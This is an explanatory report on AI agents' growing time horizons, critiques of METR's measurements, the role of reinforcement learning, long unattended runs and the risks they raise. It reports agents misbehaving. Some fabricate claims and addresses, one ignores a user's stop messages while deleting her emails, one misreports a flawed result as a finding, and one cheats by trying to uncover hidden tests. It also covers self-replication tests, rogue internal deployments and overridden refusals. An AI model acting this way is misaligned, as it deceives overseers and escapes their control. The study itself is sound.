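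*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, suggests that errors in the estimated human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. Treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Including the people who had failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since someone giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

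If METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are all wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error changes with the length of the task. For example, if the estimates are right for short tasks but twice the true value for tasks of more than a day, a measured horizon of 40 hours would really be 20. At the current growth rate, agents would then reach a true 40-hour horizon 3.6 months later than the chart shows.

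ErnestScribbler could not test for one error of this sort without more data from METR. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the times for easy tasks, and the true growth would be even faster than the chart shows.

### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 AIs had solved it, and estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time.

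The average difficulty of a task for an AI rises fairly steadily with the time it takes a person, as METR assumes, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both look like the same distance on METR's chart.

GPT-4's four-minute horizon falls inside this flat stretch. A slightly better model could have had a 15-minute horizon without being able to do much more, so the early part of the rise since 2023 overstates the progress. The later part is more reliable, because METR's method and the new one give nearly the same curves for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that growth has been exponential.

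Nguyen and Fithian tested their method by predicting results on tasks they had left out of the fit, and it beat their version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. The gain came mostly from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. METR had tried flexible curves earlier in the year without success, probably because it fitted a separate curve to each model rather than one shape to all of them, as Nguyen and Fithian did.

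However, their method also scores each AI's general ability without reference to minutes, and after rescaling, these scores match METR's horizons almost exactly. So the chart seems to track ability well even where its labels in minutes are misleading. It is unknown whether this holds for tasks longer than the 30 hours they could study, because difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate.

Cotra has a different doubt about very long tasks. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, because each action depends on the last. A project of several months is easier to divide, and most such projects may be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that can reliably manage two weeks of work might keep going almost indefinitely by splitting up a project and keeping good records. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a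 six-month project cleanly enough might take two months and need someone who understands all of it.

### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are clearer than most paid work because they contain all the information the agent needs and a program can check whether it succeeded. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR acknowledged that none of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person, and that the suite could not show whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project. Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in their collection. METR later found that scores dropped substantially when people judged all of an agent's work, not just whether it passed the tests.

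METR argues in its defence that the growth trend in time horizons applies more widely than their absolute length. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands across all economically valuable work. The November update added open-ended tasks that require judgement, and models still did worse than people on them.

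Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is too large for METR's chart to be a guide to real work. He used figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff gave to AI. Faisal reports that Naam's horizon for real work at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam's estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

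Naam took those longer estimates from an extrapolation, not from METR's measurements. The extrapolation converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks, into a METR horizon, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Staff also hand over whatever work they need done, and some of it may be impossible, whereas METR removes the impossible tasks it finds from its suite. Naam discusses this objection. Still, it is hard to explain a factor of 30 or more this way, and the gap is in the direction that METR's results on messy tasks would predict.

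For unusually well-specified work, however, the measured horizon understates what agents can do. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, each of which would take a person weeks or months, when the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. An agent writing a compiler can run test programs at any time to find out what is still broken. The length of the tasks agents can finish evidently depends a great deal on how often they get feedback about their mistakes, which is also a clue to what changed after 2023.

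### Learning from text and learning from attempts

OpenAI trained GPT-4 mainly to imitate text. In a 2025 article in his newsletter *Understanding AI*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee attributed the failure of AutoGPT and BabyAGI to this kind of training. He compared it with an experiment by the computer scientist Stéphane Ross, who trained a program to steer in a kart-racing video game by copying a human player. Small errors took the program to parts of the track where the player had rarely been. It had almost no examples to copy there, so it made larger errors and left the road. Ross got much better results when he let the program drive and had the player supply the correct steering for the positions it reached.

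A model that learns from published text likewise has few examples of people working through confusion to learn from, because people post finished programs and clear explanations far more often than full records of how they got there. The model also makes errors that hardly any person would make, as when the agent tried to open a file called "daughter_preferences.txt", so its training text can't have held many examples of someone making such an error and then recovering.

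This contrast is slightly oversimplified. Web forums contain many posts by programmers struggling with error messages, and GPT-4 also had some reinforcement learning, based on people's ratings of its answers. But those ratings rewarded good replies, which a model can give without ever finishing a thirty-step job.

Reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks rewards the finished job. Suppose the task is to fix a bug, and the project's tests show whether the bug is gone. The model works in a scaffold and tries eight times, with dozens of steps in each run. Two runs pass the tests and score 1, and the other six score 0. In a common version of the method, which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, the training program compares each run's score *R* with the average score of the group and divides by the standard deviation *σ*:

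$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two successes get +1.73 and the six failures −0.58. The program then makes the model's choices in the successful runs more likely and those in the failed runs less likely, in proportion to these numbers, without anyone having to write out a correct solution.

This is how a model can learn to recover from its own mistakes. For example, one of the two successful runs might have begun with an edit to the wrong file, after which the agent read the error message, undid the edit and found the right place. The whole run gets +1.73, including the bad edit. Over thousands of runs, though, training discourages bad edits because they are more common in failed runs, and encourages careful reading of error messages because it is more common in successful ones. The model also practises in the situations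 its own errors create, which it could not do through imitation.

The same scoring penalizes two of the ways that agents stalled in 2023. An agent scores 0 if it repeats a failed command until its budget runs out or shuts down halfway. Drift also lowers the score if it keeps the agent from finishing. But a false report in the closing message doesn't lower the score if the program only runs the tests.

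Developers probably could not have trained GPT-4 this way on the goals people gave AutoGPT, because if all eight runs fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight tries. Developers need tasks that the current model sometimes finishes, and GPT-4 almost never finished long ones. Scoring a single attempt at "increase net worth" could also take months.

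For the same reason, reinforcement learning has helped some kinds of work much more than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, credits it with gains in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The method is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

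### Reasoning before acting

In models such as o1, reinforcement learning shaped the reasoning itself. Training makes a line of reasoning that leads to a correct answer more likely, whether or not it resembles anything a person would write. Models trained this way often try an approach, detect that it fails and go back before giving an answer. AutoGPT already had GPT-4 write out its reasoning before every command, so written reasoning alone can't explain why agents now finish longer tasks.

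This lets an agent correct some mistakes before acting on them, while they do little harm. If the model plans to email the wrong supplier but corrects the error in its reasoning, it wastes a few hundred tokens and doesn't send the email.

Better reasoning should therefore help most on tasks with many steps, even if the model learns no new facts. This fits METR's findings from early 2025. In its summary of the original paper, METR attributed the agents' failures more to trouble stringing actions together than to missing skills or knowledge. The agents succeeded almost every time on tasks under four minutes, but less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours.

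The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. DeepSeek-R1 got much further in one reply than DeepSeek-V3 did without written reasoning. DeepSeek built both on the same underlying model but gave R1 far more reinforcement learning for reasoning. This is good evidence that training in reasoning makes models more reliable at carrying out many steps, though the task involved no tools, surprises or planning.

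The evidence from real agent runs is weaker. METR's reviewers found far fewer repeated failed actions in o1's failures than in GPT-4's, but the two models ran in different scaffolds. Kwa and colleagues credited the rise in horizons to better logical reasoning and tool use, and to greater reliability and self-awareness. They based this on how the models behaved, which doesn't show what in the training caused the improvements.

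### How much of the growth each cause explains

Horizons were already growing before developers trained agents with large-scale reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the growth before 2024 at about threefold a year. At that pace, GPT-4's four minutes would have become about three hours after three and a half years. A working week is about 13 times as long. The old pace accounts for between five and six of the roughly nine doublings since GPT-4, so anything that began in 2024 can explain at most about four.

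This estimate is rough because GPT-4's horizon lies in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found and because METR's tasks changed along the way. It also assumes that the older sources of progress, chiefly larger models and more training text, would have kept working as well as before. If they were becoming less effective, the newer methods contributed more than estimated.

The pattern across subjects is evidence that reinforcement learning played a large role in the acceleration. Epoch AI looked for faster progress on several measures and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems without external tools. Recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that set-up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before the first reasoning models, so it might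 have missed a change.

Reinforcement learning has lengthened the tasks agents can finish by more than some people expected and less than others did. Greenblatt had thought it plausible that a big increase in reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, despite much greater spending. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributed steadily more with each model rather than suddenly making long tasks possible.

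*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. A developer that spends 1% of its computing power on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold by moving resources from other work. Once the share is large, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing power. The November doubling time of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown yet. Developers may still have been moving resources, or something else may have started driving the growth, such as the AI tools they now use in their own research.

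The effects of reinforcement learning and reasoning are even harder to separate, because models learned to reason through reinforcement learning. An agent could in principle learn persistence from scored runs without reasoning at length, or learn to reason from mathematics alone and apply that skill in a web browser. The leading models have had both kinds of training. To separate the effects, a developer could train the same large model with and without multi-step agent tasks and compare the two versions' horizons, but none appears to have published such an experiment. Larger token budgets and better scaffolds are easier to test, and METR's comparisons found that neither had much effect on the horizons of recent models.

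## What do long unattended runs achieve now, and where do they stall?

Since early 2025, AI companies, a nonprofit and many hobbyists have in effect repeated the AutoGPT experiments with stronger models, giving agents broad goals and letting them run, now often for weeks or months. Few of these runs were strictly unattended, because people stocked shelves, wrote tests or changed the scaffold along the way.

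| Run | Goal | Duration | Human help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase (2025) | Make a profit from an office shop | About a month | Physical work | Lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase (2025) | The same, later in three cities | Several months | Physical work, new tools and procedures | Mostly profitable |
| Andon Market (2026) | Run a shop in San Francisco | Open since April | Two shop workers | Losing money in September |
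| AI Village, first goal (2025) | Raise money for charity | 30 days, a few hours a day | Advice from viewers | About $2,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run (2025) | Finish Pokémon Blue | 406 hours | A scaffold tuned during an earlier run | Finished |
| Cursor's browser (2026) | Write a web browser | About a week | Design of the agents' roles | Displayed simple pages, with faults |
| Anthropic's C compiler (2026) | Write a compiler that can build Linux | About two weeks | Tests, and a new set-up when the agents got stuck | Built Linux, except for one part |

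### Shops run by agents

In Project Vend, a real-world version of Vending-Bench's simulated business, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It had to maintain the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy. Its instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, a goal almost as broad as AutoGPT's "increase net worth". It had web search, a notes tool and access to Slack, the office's chat program, where customers could write to it.

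Claudius kept trading for the whole month and found suppliers for some very unusual requests, but it lost money through individual decisions. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into discounts. After one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were employees, Claudius announced that the discounts would end, but it was offering them again within days. It also briefly claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

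For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, added tools and gave Claudius agent colleagues, including a chief executive named Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and that the shop made money. The chief executive probably contributed little to this. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and it and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about eternal transcendence. Requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them seems to have helped more, because it then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times that were more realistic.

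Claudius still had a poor grasp of the world outside the spreadsheet. When an employee complained of theft, it offered to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. It also ran a vote on a name for the chief executive and concluded that an employee called Mihir had won the job itself. The project's supervisors had to take back control.

Customers who set out to exploit such an agent got even more out of it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes a trial in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where journalists talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock. The agent's tools worked and it carried out its decisions correctly, but it abandoned its goal of making a profit, a form of drift, because people kept asking it to. Anthropic suspected that training a model to be helpful makes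 it too accommodating to run a shop well.

Andon Labs opened a public shop, Andon Market, in San Francisco on 1 April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), its agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. At a café that Andon Labs runs the same way, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers. This took days and a long series of dependent steps, and AutoGPT could have managed little of it beyond writing the advertisement.

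The shop has had less success with customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a September visit by the local news site SFGate, which found no customers, nothing useful on sale and a business losing money fast. The agent could evidently hire staff and keep a shop open more easily than it could choose stock people wanted to buy, though one visit is a small sample and plenty of new shops lose money in their first months.

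### The AI Village and personal agents

The nonprofit Sage has run the AI Village since April 2025. Models from several companies each get a computer, share a group chat and pursue a common goal in public. Their first goal was to raise money for charity. They raised $2,000, though some of it probably came from people who were already watching, much as HustleGPT's money had. Later the agents spent hours on a contact list of 93 people that didn't exist while organising a gathering in a San Francisco park. A volunteer hosted the event, and 23 people came.

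In a contest to sell merchandise online, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly clicked in the wrong place, blamed faults in its computer, and published a plea for help from "a trapped AI". In autumn 2025 the village's Claude agents wrote about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up claims, and few arrived because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. These agents were busy the whole time, so a viewer who counted their actions would have thought the run was going well.

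OpenClaw is probably the closest successor to AutoGPT. The developer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 under an earlier name. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can use the user's accounts. The scaffold also prompts the model at regular intervals, so a run has no natural end and the agent can act without a new message.

As in 2023, the evidence consists mostly of stories that users chose to tell. One programmer had his agent contact car dealers and use each dealer's quote to bargain with the others. He reported paying $4,200 less than the list price, though he still bought the car himself. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked her agent to suggest emails to delete and to wait for her approval before acting. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to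 trigger compaction, and she believes the summary dropped her instruction. The agent began deleting emails and ignored her messages telling it to stop, so she had to run to the computer. Shiyang Chen's experiments produced the same failure under controlled conditions.

### Finishing a children's game

Pokémon is a good test of long unattended runs because the game has a definite end and takes thousands of dependent actions to reach it. Most people need about 25 to 30 hours to finish. Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt in February 2025. The agent looked at screenshots, pressed buttons and kept notes, and it spent about 78 hours in one cave. It looped much as AutoGPT had, forgetting or misreading where it had already been.

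Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the game that May, using a scaffold built by an independent developer. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), this run took 813 hours, during which the developer kept improving the scaffold, and a second run with the scaffold left unchanged took 406 hours. The scaffold helped substantially by reading the map from the game's memory, passing it to the model as text, and letting the agent call separate copies of the model to plan routes and solve puzzles.

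The agent showed two familiar faults in these runs. Once its history had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat old actions and stopped making new plans. It also spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in a later remake of the game. More memory would not have prevented this, because the false belief came from its training text.

Newer models need far fewer steps. GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, a few months after o3 took 18,184. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Latent Space listed Pokémon among the usual subjects for demonstrations. Agents have also improved quickly at Slay the Spire, a card game that requires good planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to win to winning more than 90% of their runs at the base difficulty.

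### Programs written by groups of agents

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, set hundreds of agents to write a web browser in January 2026. Its account, Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), also describes an earlier approach that failed. Twenty agents shared the work as equals, but they spent so long waiting for access to the same files that they achieved about as much as two or three would have. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

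Cursor then gave its agents separate roles. Planners study the code and write tasks, workers complete one task each, and a judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Each cycle starts fresh, which Lin considers necessary to prevent drift. The choice of model also mattered, because GPT-5.2 kept to its instructions for long periods while Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

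The agents wrote more than a million lines of code, but that number is a poor measure of how well the browser works. Programmers who downloaded the code soon noticed that many of the saved versions didn't compile and so couldn't be run, though Cursor fixed this within days. The browser also used existing libraries to read some of the code in web pages. It did display simple pages recognisably, which is far beyond AutoGPT's contact forms.

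Anthropic's compiler is easier to judge, because a compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run, and its output is either right or wrong. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the company, described the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026). He ran 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop even simpler than AutoGPT's, which started a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by saving a small file with the task's name. One agent accidentally shut down the loop it was running in, an accident that METR's dummy copy had prevented in 2023.

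The compiler is about 100,000 lines long, scores 99% on most standard tests and can build the Linux operating system. It took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session, which is how much one AutoGPT user complained of wasting.

Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he put much of his effort into the tests, because the agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined. His help mattered most when the agents tried to compile Linux. Until then, each agent could work on a different failing test. Compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the files and Claude's compiler to build the rest, which let each agent find a different fault. GCC is still needed for one part of starting up Linux that the agents never got to work. Towards the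 end, new features often broke old ones, and Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model.

### The Riemann hypothesis, checked line by line

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein's own computer checks also confirmed both this proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach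 until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the run was not unattended (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Lean rejects an invalid step as soon as someone runs the check, so the model can repair it before building on it. If errors compounded instead, even one fatal error per million lines would leave almost no chance of getting all 17 million right. Because Lean checks the steps, people only have to confirm that the theorem's statement and definitions are the right ones.

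Lean can verify that a step is valid, but not that it leads anywhere useful. Someone still has to choose an approach, and Alpöge guided that choice. So the proof is very strong evidence that agents can carry out enormous amounts of work in which steps depend on earlier ones, but much weaker evidence that they can direct that work alone.

Mathematics is less reliable without a checker. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large collection of AI-generated results on 6 October, many of them with formal versions. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others.

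### Messy tasks and matters of judgement

Most jobs have no automatic checker like Lean. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while the agent works and whether resources are limited. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. They struggled most when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information that nobody had pointed them to.

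These tasks were fairly tidy, averaging 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, with none above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. However, success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau. This is evidence against the idea that agents had improved only at tidy tasks, at least up to early 2025.

Agents may struggle with real work partly because they don't know the code. Kwa and colleagues also tested agents on a few real problems from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these problems as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. An agent that has never seen a company's code is in the same position as a contractor every time it starts.

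METR's newer tests show the same unevenness in much stronger models. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before (METR, 2026). On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) later found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks a program can verify, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

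Newsroom America describes two of the judgement tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America also reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models are now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. This is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful, unless the bar is set lower than usefulness. Either way, the models have improved, but three coarse grades are not enough to measure how fast.

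### Epoch AI's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models as agents on 11 tasks that staff at Epoch AI, a research institute, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They scored each result against the list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65%, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

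One mistake involved no failed command. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about what those models could do. A careful person would have asked why so many answers were missing. In the graphics task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of the house style and still produced a crowded chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

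Hong and colleagues point out that meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put the models 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier ones. The scores could also rise for a long time before many tasks pass, because a single unmet requirement fails a task.

The agents' failure on every task looks worse than it is, because the test drops tasks once agents can do them. For example, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and the institute now partly automates that step. But when Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with new models in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, again no model met the standard for an employee on the remaining tasks.

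### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), a report on the company's own researchers, gives the largest set of figures on real work. It estimates how often agents completed researchers' assignments without anyone stepping in.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

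Both rates rose a lot, but The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may just have learned which tasks to delegate.

If a six-hour task were just two consecutive three-hour tasks, each with the same chance of failure, the October success rate for the longer tasks would be about 0.46², or 21%. The actual rate was 35%, which suggests that length matters less than compounding predicts, and that some tasks suit agents at any length while others don't. METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggested the same.

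These rates are much lower than METR's tests suggest. A METR-style curve fitted to the two October figures has its 50% success point at a little over two hours, while the strongest public models reach about a working week in METR's suite. As in Naam's comparison, some of the gap may come from tasks that were impossible or badly explained. A run that needed one short correction also doesn't count as unaided.

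Brief human corrections evidently still rescue many long runs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in the data behind the announcement, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention.

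The type of work made a bigger difference than its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts agents' 79% success rate at monitoring training runs with their 25% success rate at writing the complex code that runs finished models. The low rate for code doesn't fit neatly with the idea that agents succeed wherever a machine can check the result, because software can test such code fairly directly. Perhaps the tests are slow or incomplete, or the code depends on many other systems that the agent can't see. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop" (large amounts of plausible but poor work).

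### How recent agents fail as tasks get longer

Success rates don't explain what goes wrong. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for causes by making the same tasks longer in controlled stages. Their test, HORIZON, defines a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it. Buying headphones for less than $200, for example, has a length of eight, even if an agent takes more actions. The researchers lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps, such as an extra permission check, or by joining several tasks together.

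They collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on websites, a computer's operating system, databases and simulated robots. A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories:

- The agent misses a change in its environment, such as a command that failed because it lacked permission.
- It misunderstands the instruction, or the instruction is unclear.
- It relies on a false assumption, for example that every table in a database has a column for the creation date.
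- It plans badly, as when it deletes a backup before the new copy is complete.
- It builds on its own earlier mistakes.
- It can't keep or find the information it needs.
- It forgets a constraint it was following earlier.

As tasks got longer, planning and memory failures became the most common. The length at which agents broke down varied widely depending on the environment. A simulated robot that could reliably move one block might fail completely at three steps in a row, while agents on websites handled tasks of similar length.

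METR's reviewers, by contrast, blamed planning for only a small share of failures. Part of the disagreement arises because HORIZON allows several labels per run and METR allowed only one. In HORIZON, if an agent forgets a rule and then makes a plan without it, the run counts as both a memory failure and a planning failure. HORIZON has no category for giving up or for falsely declaring success, so it can't show whether those failures have become rarer.

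The sorting is also less certain than you might expect from the number of runs. Wang and colleagues checked it on 40 runs. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two people agreed at 0.61 and the model agreed with people at 0.84. The model can hardly be more reliable than the people it imitates, so the 0.84 probably compares it with labels the people had already settled between them. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't solve the problem and that agents need better methods for planning and memory. Their experiment doesn't really test this conclusion, because it varies task length more than model strength, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones they used.

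### Which stalls have become rare

Accounts of recent runs now rarely mention malformed commands or agents that repeat one failed action all night. No one has published a count of looping for the newest models to compare with METR's earlier one, but an agent that looped like AutoGPT could not have finished Pokémon or built a compiler. Looping now occurs mainly in groups, where agents undo each other's work. Agents also seem to quit after a few steps much less often, and scaffolds now restart them when they do.

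Agents still drift in runs that involve other people or exceed the context window. In both the newsroom's shop and Summer Yue's inbox, an agent worked quickly and competently towards something its owner did not want.

False success is the failure that has changed most since AutoGPT made up test readers. A current model can do most of the work and may still pass the check in the wrong way. METR (2026) detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any public model it had tested in the same simple scaffold. The model could make progress on such tasks, but its cheating included attempts to uncover the hidden tests that would score its work.

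The remaining failures are harder to call stalls. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest models' weaknesses are harder to describe because they no longer consist of simple errors or hallucinations. Andon Market stayed open, and GPT-6 Astra finished its pilot experiment and wrote it up. Both runs went wrong without stopping or repeating themselves, and it took a reporter in the empty shop and a researcher who knew the subject to notice.

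## What does longer autonomy mean for risk?

In 2023, people gave agents openly harmful goals, with little effect. ChaosGPT's programmer told it to wipe out humanity and switched off the approval step, but it produced only a few tweets. This suggests that the agents' incompetence was the main safeguard.

ChaosGPT is weak evidence that limited ability kept early agents from causing harm, because none of its commands could have hurt anyone. METR's Harvard phishing test is better evidence, because the researchers overrode the model's refusals ten times. Its training to avoid harm no longer stopped it, but the agent still couldn't put a convincing fake login page online.

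This safeguard can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Training an agent to recover from its mistakes when it fixes bugs also makes it better at recovering from mistakes when it does something harmful.

### Which limits held back which risks

Four risks depend at least partly on agents working for a long time without supervision, and different limits held each of them back.

| Risk | Main limits in 2023 | Main limits in late 2026 |
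|---|---|---|
| A user sets a harmful goal | Poor tools, compounding errors | Refusals, monitoring, planning for very large goals |
| An agent copies itself and keeps running | Poor tools, compounding errors | Money, identity checks, staying undetected |
| Agents do AI research unsupervised | Weak planning, compounding errors | Judgement about what is worth doing |
| An agent pursues a mistaken goal | Lack of persistence | Someone noticing in time |

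The last risk has changed the most. The persistence that makes an agent more useful when its goal is right also lets it do more damage when it misunderstands the goal. Giving up early used to limit that damage. The agent that strayed from waterproof shoes to shoelaces wasted a few cents. Summer Yue's agent, which had apparently lost her instruction to wait, kept deleting emails until she reached the computer.

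### Could an agent copy itself and keep running?

In its 2023 study, ARC Evals examined whether agents were close to surviving without an owner and found that they were not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, returned to the question in 2025 with a set of tests called RepliBench. RepliBench divides replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of the developer's systems, installing the copy on new machines, and keeping it running there.

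RepliBench has 20 groups of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the groups. When only the hardest versions of the tasks counted, that fell to nine groups. Agents could rent servers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble with identity checks at financial and cloud companies and with setting up copies of themselves that would last. AISI concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

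Allowing ten tries is generous, because an agent that succeeds on only 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. With only one attempt at each stage, the same agent would get through four such stages about once in 40,000 runs. How much this low success rate protects anyone depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An agent that fails to rent a server can try another company, but a failed attempt to take the weights may alert the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so copying one doesn't require getting past a developer's security.

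Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, so its results are weak evidence about current models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers newer ones. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR then assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. It expected the robustness that such deployments could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months.

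A rogue deployment inside a company is easier for an agent than the escape that RepliBench tests for. The company already runs the model on computers it pays for, so the agent doesn't need money or a way to get the weights out. Keeping the copies running was the hard part in both assessments.

"Plausibly" is a weak word, and METR wasn't reporting an actual rogue deployment. If the companies' influence changed the report, it probably made it milder. They could redact non-public information or withdraw without anyone disclosing it, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central.

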